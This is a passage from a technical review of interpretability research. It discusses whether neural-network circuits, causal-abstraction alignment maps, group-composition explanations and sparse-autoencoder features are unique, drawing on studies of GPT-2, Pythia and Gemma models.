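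In these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent and were 58 per cent accurate on the other rule, where guessing would give 50 per cent. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they are present.

But the two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit for one will do badly on the other. The method would also detect if Pythia had one mechanism for common words and another for rare ones, because each would fail on the other's inputs. It would not detect two general mechanisms that could each copy any word, because their circuits would transfer perfectly. The evidence therefore supports "one mechanism" only in the sense that the model doesn't use different mechanisms for common and rare words.

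The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen, Jin and colleagues found that different sets of connections can do the same task, and Makou and colleagues found that such differences are not evidence of different mechanisms. The two circuits in GPT-2 would also count as equivalent by the standard of transfer, since both get every sentence right.

### Counting connections or components

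How much two circuits seem to differ also depends on the unit of comparison. The two GPT-2 circuits shared only 4.1 per cent of their connections but 64 per cent of their attention heads and MLPs. Much of that 64 per cent would be expected by chance, because each circuit used about 70 per cent of all the components, and random selections of that size would share about 54 per cent.

The unit matters even more for evaluation. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If a search selects one of a head's fifty outgoing connections, source-level evaluation also keeps the other forty-nine.

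Source-level scoring can make a poor circuit look excellent. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions scored 12 per cent at the edge level and about 97 per cent at the source level. The increase was at least 22 percentage points in each of the five models. Makou and colleagues reasonably recommend edge-level scores for comparing circuits, because source-level scores include the effects of connections that the search rejected.

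### What the search has to preserve

Some of the difference between the studies comes from what they require of a circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues set all connections outside the circuit to zero and require only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, so a circuit could pass even if it gave both names very low probabilities. Makou and colleagues fill the connections outside the circuit with values from a similar prompt, and they aim to preserve the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

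*All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes comparisons that separate these choices. The researchers ran ACDC on the Mary and John task with different orderings of the heads in each layer, filling the removed connections with either zeros or values from another prompt. They also ran Edge Pruning, which always uses values from another prompt, with different random seeds, and set it to preserve either the choice between the names or the full set of probabilities.

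| Search and requirement | Average connections | Shared by all runs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 of 6,951 (4%) | 87.5% |
| ACDC, replacement values | 353 | 174 of 608 (29%) | 90.8% |
| Edge Pruning, choice between names | 320 | 35 of 644 (5%) | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, all probabilities | 499 | 226 of 787 (29%) | 97.0% |

Both stricter requirements made the circuits much more alike. The ACDC circuits became more alike even though they were smaller, which should have reduced chance overlap.

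Both effects have likely explanations. A replacement prompt supplies everything the two sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to carry what differs. With zeros, the circuit has to work in a network far from its normal state, where shortcuts like the one with three connections may succeed. Preserving all the probabilities is much harder than preserving one comparison. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so each sentence adds about 50,000 numbers to match instead of one, and the counting argument is no longer a reason to expect many solutions.

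Chen, Jin and colleagues interpret the second effect differently. They suggest that preserving all the probabilities makes the search keep connections unrelated to the task, so the circuits only appear stable. This may be partly right, since those circuits were larger and slightly less accurate. But if the aim is to explain what the model does, a circuit that reproduces only one comparison leaves most of the model's output unexplained.

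Neither requirement produced a unique circuit. Even in the more consistent rows of the table, fewer than a third of the connections appeared in every run. The nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 are an extreme case, found with the looser version of both requirements and a penalty on overlap. Circuits still differ between runs with the stricter versions and no penalty, though less.

### Spare connections and arbitrary choices

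Two searches can disagree because the network contains more than one working route, or because the search makes arbitrary choices. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how having several routes can lead to arbitrary choices. It describes circuits using three kinds of gate. At an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs; at an OR gate, any one is enough; and at an ADDER gate, each input contributes a separate amount.

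A search like ACDC starts with the intact model and removes connections one at a time. At an OR gate with two inputs, it can remove the first without any effect, but then it has to keep the second. If it had tried them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first. This may be why reordering the heads changed ACDC's results. A small, faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so a network with ten such gates has 1,024 equally small circuits.

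Researchers can find the missing connections by instead running the model on an altered prompt and restoring the original values one at a time. Restoring either input to an OR gate has an effect, so this second search finds both. But it misses AND gates, where restoring one input has no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore combine the two searches. Connections that only the second search finds belong to OR gates, and those that only the first finds belong to AND gates. They found that OR gates in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function.

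Other disagreements come from the search alone. Wu and Barez looked for a small circuit that explained GPT-2 small's answer to one Mary and John sentence. The search failed on that sentence, but searches on paraphrases found small circuits that worked on the original, so the first search had missed circuits that existed. Wu and Barez attribute such failures to noisy estimates of each connection's importance and to scoring connections separately when they work in combination.

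### Are backup heads a second circuit?

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small seem to be the clearest case of a second route. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported similar behaviour in factual recall, where another attention layer compensated after they disabled one. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in many later layers of several models, using ordinary text rather than a single task. They describe it as imperfect and noisy.

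When a researcher disables one component, a later one can seem to repair some of the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) attributes this to the later component no longer opposing the missing signal, rather than to a backup switching on. Suppose a head adds 5 to the right answer's lead and a later component responds by subtracting 2, leaving a lead of 3. If the head is disabled, the later component has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the lead falls to 0 instead of −2.

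To distinguish a switch from a steady response, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal in steps instead of deleting it. Their model of a component's contribution is a straight line:

contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it has the value from the opposite kind of prompt. The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. In the example above, own is 0 and γ is −2, so halving the signal changes the contribution from −2 to −1. If the component were a backup that switched on only after a failure, its contribution would not change until the signal was weak enough.

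The researchers tested 81 units, mostly in later layers, in four language models that judged statements true or false. The contributions of 68 units rose or fell steadily with the signal, and 52 of these units opposed it. Lines fitted to three signal strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

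Ahmad and colleagues argue that this one mechanism explains self-repair, but the other three heads suggest that it may not be the full explanation. For the seven that fit, disabling a head reveals a component that was already active in the intact model, not a second circuit in reserve. In the intact model, that component does the opposite of what a backup should do.

### Removing a whole circuit

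A more direct way to look for a second circuit is to remove the first and keep everything else. If GPT-2 small had two independent circuits for the Mary and John task, the second should still work.

The results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* allow a rough version of this test. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed the first of their two circuits, the model chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. So the second circuit either depends on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or works only when the rest of the model is switched off. Either way, it is not an independent backup in the intact model. In Pythia, removing a single circuit reduced accuracy on the copying task to zero in 69 of 75 cases.

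This evidence is limited because the search in GPT-2 was designed to find circuits whose removal would ruin performance, and cutting over a thousand connections may do general damage. But it counts against the claim by Chen, Jin and colleagues that their circuits are separate mechanisms, all active during normal operation. They showed only that each circuit can do the task alone.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the search is unstable and that several small circuits can be equally valid, but they say that only targeted removal of several circuits could show whether the model has independent routes. The evidence so far fits a network with many spare connections better than one with many spare circuits.

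They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most searches find, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments. The main obstacle is computing time, since their 75 searches for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours.

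## Can one network be said to run several different algorithms?

Two circuits in GPT-2 small can share almost no connections and still follow the same steps. The non-uniqueness would be deeper if one network fit several algorithms with different steps. Researchers usually say that a network implements an algorithm if some alignment map turns the network's state into coordinates that behave like the algorithm's variables. The definition allows any invertible map, not only rotations. The map must be invertible so that no information disappears when the researcher translates the state, swaps some coordinates and translates the result back.

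Allowing any invertible function to serve as an alignment map leaves too much freedom. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, such maps can align every network that performs a task with every algorithm for that task, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent.

### The construction on four inputs

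A small network can compute the logical AND of two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold a and b, and it outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1.5. A more roundabout algorithm for the same task first checks whether a and b are equal, then outputs "true" if they are equal and a is 1. This algorithm always gives the right answer, but the network has no neuron that represents whether a and b are equal, and it computes its output without that step.

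The method in the proof gives a map under which this algorithm passes anyway:

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and give the hidden state of input k the new coordinates (k, k). Either coordinate now identifies the input. Let the first one carry the variable, so that 1 and 4 mean "same" while 2 and 3 mean "different".
2. Work out what each swap should do. Copying the first coordinate from (1, 1) into the run on (1, 0) gives (4, 2), which no input produces. The algorithm predicts "true", because a is 1 and the variable now reads "same". So let (4, 2) stand for an unused pair of neuron values that makes the network output "true", such as (2, 2). The reverse swap gives (2, 4) and should produce "false", so let it stand for (−1, 0). Treat the other ten mixed pairs in the same way, with a different state for each.
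3. Extend the map to all remaining states in any way that keeps it invertible.

All 16 swaps now pass, but only because the map contains the algorithm's outputs and, for each swap, puts the network into a state that produces the right one.

No linear map can do this. Under a linear map, a swap changes the state by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. That difference is the same for base (1, 0) with source (0, 0) as for base (1, 1) with source (0, 1), since in both cases a falls from 1 to 0 and b is unchanged. The algorithm predicts "true" for the first pair, so the swap must raise the neurons' sum from 1 to more than 1.5. It predicts "false" for the second pair, so the same change would also have to lower the sum from 2 to 1.5 or less, which is impossible.

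### What the theorem assumes

The construction needs distinct inputs to have distinct states. If the network stored only the sum a + b, which is enough to compute AND, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would share a state, and setting the variable to "same" would have the same effect on both. But the algorithm predicts "true" for the first and "false" for the second, so no map could make the algorithm pass. The later layers must also be able to produce every output from some state, or some of the mixed pairs would have no suitable state to map to.

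The remaining assumptions are that one could list the inputs in order, as with text, that the network has enough neurons for the algorithm's variables, with one to spare in each layer, and that it performs the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer represents different inputs differently with probability 1, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but they cite evidence that this rarely matters in practice. The conditions therefore exclude few of the networks that people want to explain.

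The theorem doesn't show that a network can be mapped to algorithms for tasks the network can't do. It also proves only that a suitable map exists, and the map could be far too complicated to learn from examples.

### Learning the maps in practice

To see how much of this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. Their network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. They compared three kinds of map: the identity, which leaves the neurons unchanged; a linear map of the kind DAS learns; and a RevNet, a neural network that computes an invertible non-linear function.

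One algorithm they tested compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. With the linear map, its IIA fell substantially in the third layer. A researcher would normally conclude that the network had finished using the separate comparisons by then. With the RevNet, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

The RevNet failed with an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, where the IIA stayed near 50 per cent, the level of guessing. It reached an IIA above 99 per cent on a training set of 1,000 examples, but could not fit 1.28 million. The network had apparently kept the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same hidden state. But inputs with the same comparison results had extremely similar states, and the researchers suspect that the RevNet was too small to separate them. DAS had also failed to find the first object in a network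 trained on this task, and the new result suggests that such a failure doesn't mean the network has discarded the object.

The most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a network with random weights. This goes beyond the theorem, because an untrained network can't do the task.

The same thing happened when the researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the first or the second name occurs twice. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a RevNet as the map, randomly initialised models of every size reached an IIA of 100 per cent. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after training than before it, perhaps because training had made their states harder to tell apart.

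Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave a nearly perfect IIA at every step, including step 0. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's accuracy.

A random network can pass because its state still differs from sentence to sentence, and a flexible map can learn which sentence produced which state. The new test sentences reused names from the training sentences. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they found no working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. This is the most informative result in the paper, although it comes from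 one layer of one size of model. It suggests that the map for the random network had learned what to do with particular names, while the map for the trained network used something general that the model had learned.

In another experiment, the researchers trained two networks on the same task, each to use a different algorithm. Each input was three pairs of vectors, and the answer was "true" if the second pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. The first network's algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third pairs both match, then returns "true" if either condition holds. The second network's algorithm checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third pair matches, then returns "true" if both conditions hold. With a linear map, the algorithm each network was trained to use scored perfectly at the second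 layer, and the other algorithm scored about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With a RevNet, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both networks.

The linear map identified the right algorithm and the RevNet did not. But training had forced each network to keep its variables in separate groups of neurons, where a linear map is bound to find them. The experiment therefore couldn't show how often a linear map would miss a variable stored in some other way.

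Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for.

### An old argument about rocks

Philosophers of mind had already raised this problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever someone can map its states to the program's states, then running a program is trivial. For example, a rock might warm from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees, and a simple machine might pass through states A, B and A. If we label 20 and 22 degrees "A" and 21 degrees "B", the rock counts as having run the machine's program.

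The labels don't specify what the rock would have done if the machine had been in a different state. David Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter definition in 1996. The system must divide into parts whose causal relations to each other match the program's, including in situations that never arise. A warming rock doesn't obviously meet that standard. Interchange interventions test much the same requirement by putting the network into situations that its inputs wouldn't produce.

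The theorem shows that even this requirement is too weak when the map is unrestricted. In the AND network, the new coordinates are separate parts, and every swap has the predicted effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument.

They respond by separating implementation from explanation. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map makes the interventions work, however strange the map. The theory of causation they start from says that a causal explanation should let us work out how to control a system and what would happen if things were different, and such a map does both. But they hold that a claim of this kind can be true without explaining much.

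Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the task with two pairs. It computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It has no variable for whether the second pair matches, but one can recover that fact from its two variables, which agree exactly when the second pair matches. The circuit therefore implements the obvious algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. But to change the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second, a researcher has to set a value and also replace the rule that produces the final answer. They write that if a child solved the task as this circuit does, we might not want to say that she had used the obvious algorithm.

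They argue that the strange map lacks predictive value. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of outputs from one frozen network. A child with a general way of telling "same" from "different" should be able to compare arrows after practising on shapes and faces. A map fitted to shapes and faces supports that prediction only if it also takes arrows to the same variable without being changed.

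On one account, a part of a system represents a fact if it carries information about the fact, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent it. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with this exception written into it would predict the network's output perfectly, while an algorithm with a plain "same" variable would mispredict the output for that pair. But only the plain algorithm lets us say that the network made a mistake. So to say what a network represents, we sometimes have to prefer the less accurate algorithm, usually because it is simpler or more general.

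The experiment with new names supports the emphasis on generalisation, since it distinguished the trained model from the random one when ordinary IIA could not. Geiger, Harding and Icard also suggest that the strange maps are hard to find, writing that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. The RevNets did fail on the algorithm that stores the first object, but they learned several of the other maps almost perfectly.

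Generalisation doesn't settle every case either. The AND network has only four inputs, so there are no new ones to test it on, and two algorithms that both generalise fully might pass equally well. The paper accepts that the right restriction on maps may depend on the system, the task and what the researcher wants to explain.

### Is linearity a principled limit?

Most researchers restrict the map to be linear. One good reason is that the parts of a network usually begin by taking weighted sums of the state, so they can directly read a variable that lies along a direction. But a variable that only an eight-layer RevNet can extract may require more computation than the rest of the network performs. Results from linear maps also tracked the model's performance during training, and they identified the right algorithm in cases where the researchers knew it.

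But networks also apply non-linear functions between these sums, so they may not store every variable linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store which symbol occurred and its size to store the symbol's position. No linear map can separate the two. The three researchers knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, but the many successful searches they list all assumed linearity, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that these models have none.

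Requiring maps to be linear also doesn't rule out every spurious pass, because a linear map can join unrelated parts of the state. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy on the task, so those maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Linearity doesn't always leave a single answer either, since the linear two-neuron network has infinitely many correct accounts that use only linear maps.

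Sutter and colleagues' results incline them to think that language models store variables linearly, but they can't formalize this intuition. They compare the problem to an earlier debate about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's state without intervening on it. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers proposed testing probes on arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy against complexity, or measuring how long a description the probe needs, but they never settled the debate.

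Linearity is therefore best treated as a convenient restriction that is partly justified. Reporting the IIA for maps of increasing complexity would be more informative than choosing one kind in advance. In the Pythia experiments, the eight-layer RevNet's perfect scores gave almost no evidence of what the model had learned. The useful evidence was that simpler and simpler maps became sufficient.

### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

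Whether a map mixes variables may also matter more than whether it is linear. Some methods for learning representations guarantee block identifiability, which means that training will recover each group of underlying factors as a block of coordinates, but the coordinates inside a block may take any form. Two models' coordinates for the same block could therefore be related by a complicated non-linear map.

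The theorem of Zaghw and colleagues on groups of coordinates implies that this remaining freedom is harmless, however non-linear the relation, as long as the researcher intervenes on whole blocks. The theorem does not guarantee this for a map that mixes blocks, even a linear one.

The a/b directions in the two-neuron network were a linear mixture of this kind. The construction for the AND network mixes variables even more thoroughly, because each new coordinate identifies the entire input.

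Mixing blocks doesn't always invalidate an explanation. Suppose one block holds x₁ and x₂ and another holds x₃ and x₄, each of them 0 or 1, and the concepts are "x₁ and x₂ differ" and "x₃ and x₄ differ". Flipping both x₁ and x₂ only when x₃ is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether x₁ and x₂ differ, so this particular explanation remains valid.

The researchers also tried the idea on learned representations. They generated data from two pairs of numbers, trained eleven autoencoders on it, each with one block per pair, and kept the five that reconstructed the data well enough. They chose one of these as a reference, edited one of its blocks to change one of the original numbers, and carried the edit over to the other four. The edited outputs had normalised errors of 0.009 to 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction by the same four models. The edit therefore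 kept its meaning quite well, though the architecture already matched the way the researchers had generated the data.

The theorem helps once a researcher has a correct account and knows its blocks. It doesn't show how to find the blocks in a language model, or how to choose between two accounts that start from different blocks.

### Three explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

Rival algorithms can also arise without an exotic map, as they did for small networks trained on group composition. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. For example, the rearrangements of five objects form a group with 120 members. The network receives two members, a and b, and must output their combination.

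Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with matrix representations, which assign a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. A clock with six hours, numbered 0 to 5, gives a simple example. Adding hours is the group's operation, and the matrix for hour a rotates the plane by 60 degrees times a. To add 2 and 5, the network would combine rotations of 120 and 300 degrees into one of 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees. It then scores every possible answer c with the formula

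score(c) = 2 · cos(60° · (a + b − c))

The right answer, 1, scores 2. Its neighbours 0 and 2 each score 1, while 3 and 5 each score −1, and 4 scores −2. For other groups, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b by the matrix that undoes c, then adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum is largest when c is the combination of a and b. An earlier trigonometric explanation of networks that add numbers on a 113-hour clock is a special case of this method.

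The paper's main network, trained on the rearrangements of five objects, had one layer of 128 neurons and used two representations. The "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of exchanges. The "standard" representation uses four-by-four matrices and distinguishes all 120 rearrangements. Seven neurons computed the sign representation, 119 computed the standard one, and two were always off. Predictions based on the two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with those predictions lowered the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70 per cent.

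In one sense, this network does run several algorithms. It computes a score from each representation and adds the scores. During training it also contained a memorised solution alongside the general one, and both fitted the training data. These algorithms don't conflict, because each makes a different contribution to the output. The later dispute, by contrast, was about how the same neurons work.

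In 2023 Stander and colleagues explained such networks with cosets instead. To get a coset, one takes a smaller group inside the larger one and shifts all its members by the same amount. On the six-hour clock, {0, 3} is a smaller group with the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and {0, 2, 4} is another with the cosets {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}. An algorithm can add 2 and 5 using only cosets. Both numbers are in {2, 5}, and any two members of that coset add up to a member of {1, 4}. One number is even and the other odd, so the answer is also in {1, 3, 5}. Only 1 is in both. (Where the order of operations matters, as with rearrangements, shifting from the left and from the right can give different cosets, and the bookkeeping is harder.)

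The two algorithms have different intermediate steps, but much of the evidence for one is also evidence for the other. Consider a neuron that is 1 for the hours 0 and 3 and 0 for the rest. Its value for hour a is

1/3 + 2/3 · cos(120° · a)

The cosine is an entry in a rotation matrix, so the same neuron detects a coset and stores part of a representation. The same is true for the rearrangements, where the sign divides them into two cosets, even and odd. The entries of the standard representation, together with a constant, carry the same information as a list of facts like "the first object moves to third place", and each of these facts is true only of the rearrangements in one coset.

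Chughtai and colleagues found that the two representations explained almost all the variance in the weights that read in a and b. Neurons that detect these cosets would produce the same result.

Their evidence about the hidden layer was also less decisive than it looked. Removing the part of the activations that represents the combination of a and b in standard form raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that represent a and b separately made no difference. This shows that the layer's output contains the combination, but not that the layer computed it by multiplying matrices, because any method that gives the right answer must produce something that depends on the combination. For the 119 standard neurons, the combination accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance, and another 12.1 per cent fitted no part of the explanation. The researchers suggested that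 this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a ReLU.

In 2024 a team led by Wilson Wu concluded that both accounts were incomplete. They proposed a fuller one and checked it with compact proofs, which use an explanation to derive a guarantee of the network's accuracy from its weights. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements would also establish its accuracy, but a compact proof is meant to require less computation. For example, if the explanation is that a neuron responds in the same way to all members of a coset, the proof can handle them together. Wherever the weights depart from the explanation, the proof has to assume the worst case, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

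This makes a compact proof a stricter test than explained variance. An explanation can account for most of the variance in a layer and still leave out the step that produces the right answer, and then it will give a poor guarantee. But a good guarantee doesn't make an explanation unique, since a different one might support an equally short proof. The method also needs a precise definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for rearrangements of five objects but not for most of what a language model does.

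## Do larger sparse autoencoders reach the smallest features?

Researchers arrive at rival algorithms for one network because they begin with a hypothesis and then look for its variables. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without a hypothesis, but those features change a great deal as the SAE gets larger, although some may stay the same. If a large enough SAE listed the basic units a network computes with, researchers could state every explanation in those units and would have much less to disagree about.

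### How an SAE chooses its directions

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values f, then turns that list into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The function σ is often a ReLU, which leaves most latents at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training minimises

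loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises lists that are not sparse, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger. S(f) is often the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 penalty. Some SAEs have no such penalty and instead keep only the k largest values on each input.

Sparsity matters because the dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers at each token position, and an SAE for it may have 49,152 latents. Since 768 independent directions can rebuild any vector exactly, the full dictionary can do so in infinitely many ways. A limit on active latents rules out most of these, but it leaves a single answer only if the dictionary meets further conditions, such as having no two directions that are too similar. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers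 have little idea whether trained SAEs meet them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't separate them, whatever the dictionary.

Some researchers still hoped that a sufficiently large SAE would find a set of features that is unique, complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such features canonical units.

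### Splitting and merging

Feature splitting was the first sign of a problem. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This split could be a harmless increase in detail, but a larger SAE can also gain latents by combining features that a smaller one kept separate.

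Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes in perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with six latents has one for each colour and each shape. A blue square activates two of them, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination. The "blue square" direction lies midway between "blue" and "square", and a value of √2 (about 1.41) reproduces the same activation exactly. The larger dictionary therefore reduces the penalty by 29 per cent and halves the number of active latents, although it contains no new information and has no latent for "blue".

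With an L1 penalty, this process has no natural end. Dorrell (2026) observes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that whenever an activation needs two latents, a single latent pointing in its direction would incur a smaller penalty. Given unlimited latents, the best dictionary has a separate one for every direction in which the data lie. The number of latents in such a dictionary depends more on the dataset than on the network.

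Dorrell also proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another one is, unless their directions are identical. Every labrador is a dog, so "dog" and "labrador" can't each have a latent with its own direction. The SAE has to replace them with categories that exclude each other. Dorrell checked every pair among 3,700 frequently active latents in an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found none that broke the rule. A researcher who sees no hierarchies in such an SAE therefore can't conclude that the network has none.

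### Feature absorption

A dictionary can also keep the general latent but give it exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2 2B, they found a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead.

The penalty causes this. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs are the word "short", and another 20 per cent are other words that start with S. If the "short" and "starts with S" latents are both active on "short", the average penalty is 0.20 · 1 + 0.05 · 2 = 0.30. If the "short" latent absorbs the "starts with S" direction and is the only one active on that word, the average is 0.20 · 1 + 0.05 · 1.41, or about 0.27. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases.

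Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, even though it had enough latents for both.

The researchers also checked that Gemma uses the absorbed part. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but its value on "short" is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent made Gemma much worse at naming the word's first letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

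Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it became more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. It is a worse problem than ordinary splitting for anyone using a latent as a detector. If "starts with L" splits into one latent for capitals and one for lower case, a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", and a researcher looking at that latent would have no reason to expect this.

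### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues wanted to know how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much repeats a smaller one. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and used two public SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

Their method, SAE stitching, adds a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, they call the latent novel, because it adds information the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, they call it a reconstruction latent, because it duplicates information already in the smaller SAE. They swap reconstruction latents in for their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

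Testing every combination would take too long, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent in the larger GPT-2 SAE counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. The threshold for Gemma was 0.4.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 from its usual level, and the larger SAE's by 0.29. The researchers could move step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the others. The swaps usually reduced the number of active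 latents, as one would expect if larger dictionaries describe the same information more sparsely.

The novel latents show that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, but the sorting rule is only approximate. A latent that merges two perpendicular features equally has a similarity of 0.71 to each and barely counts as a reconstruction latent. One that merges three equally has a similarity of 0.58 to each and counts as novel, although it adds nothing new. Leask and colleagues confirmed that latents below the threshold tended to improve the reconstruction, so the group as a whole carries new information.

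None of the SAE sizes tested looked complete. The error was still falling at the last doubling in size, from 1.21 to 1.14, but this is weaker evidence because merging features also lets an SAE fit more into the same number of active latents.

### Taking a latent apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four of them.

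Many of the latents divided into meta-latents that made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein had meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

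The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore look like combinations of latents from a smaller one.

This is good evidence that the latents of a large SAE overlap in meaningful ways, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' directions. GPT-2 might have a separate direction for Einstein that lies near its direction for scientists, and a meta-SAE would still find "scientist" in it. Leask and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the parts separately. The experiment on "short" tested this for one part of one latent and found that the model uses the absorbed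 first letter. The meta-latents aren't indivisible features either, because they come from another SAE, whose size and training can also cause it to merge features.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, because small dictionaries omit some features and large ones combine features. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and did not test very large SAEs.

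### A theory in which atoms exist

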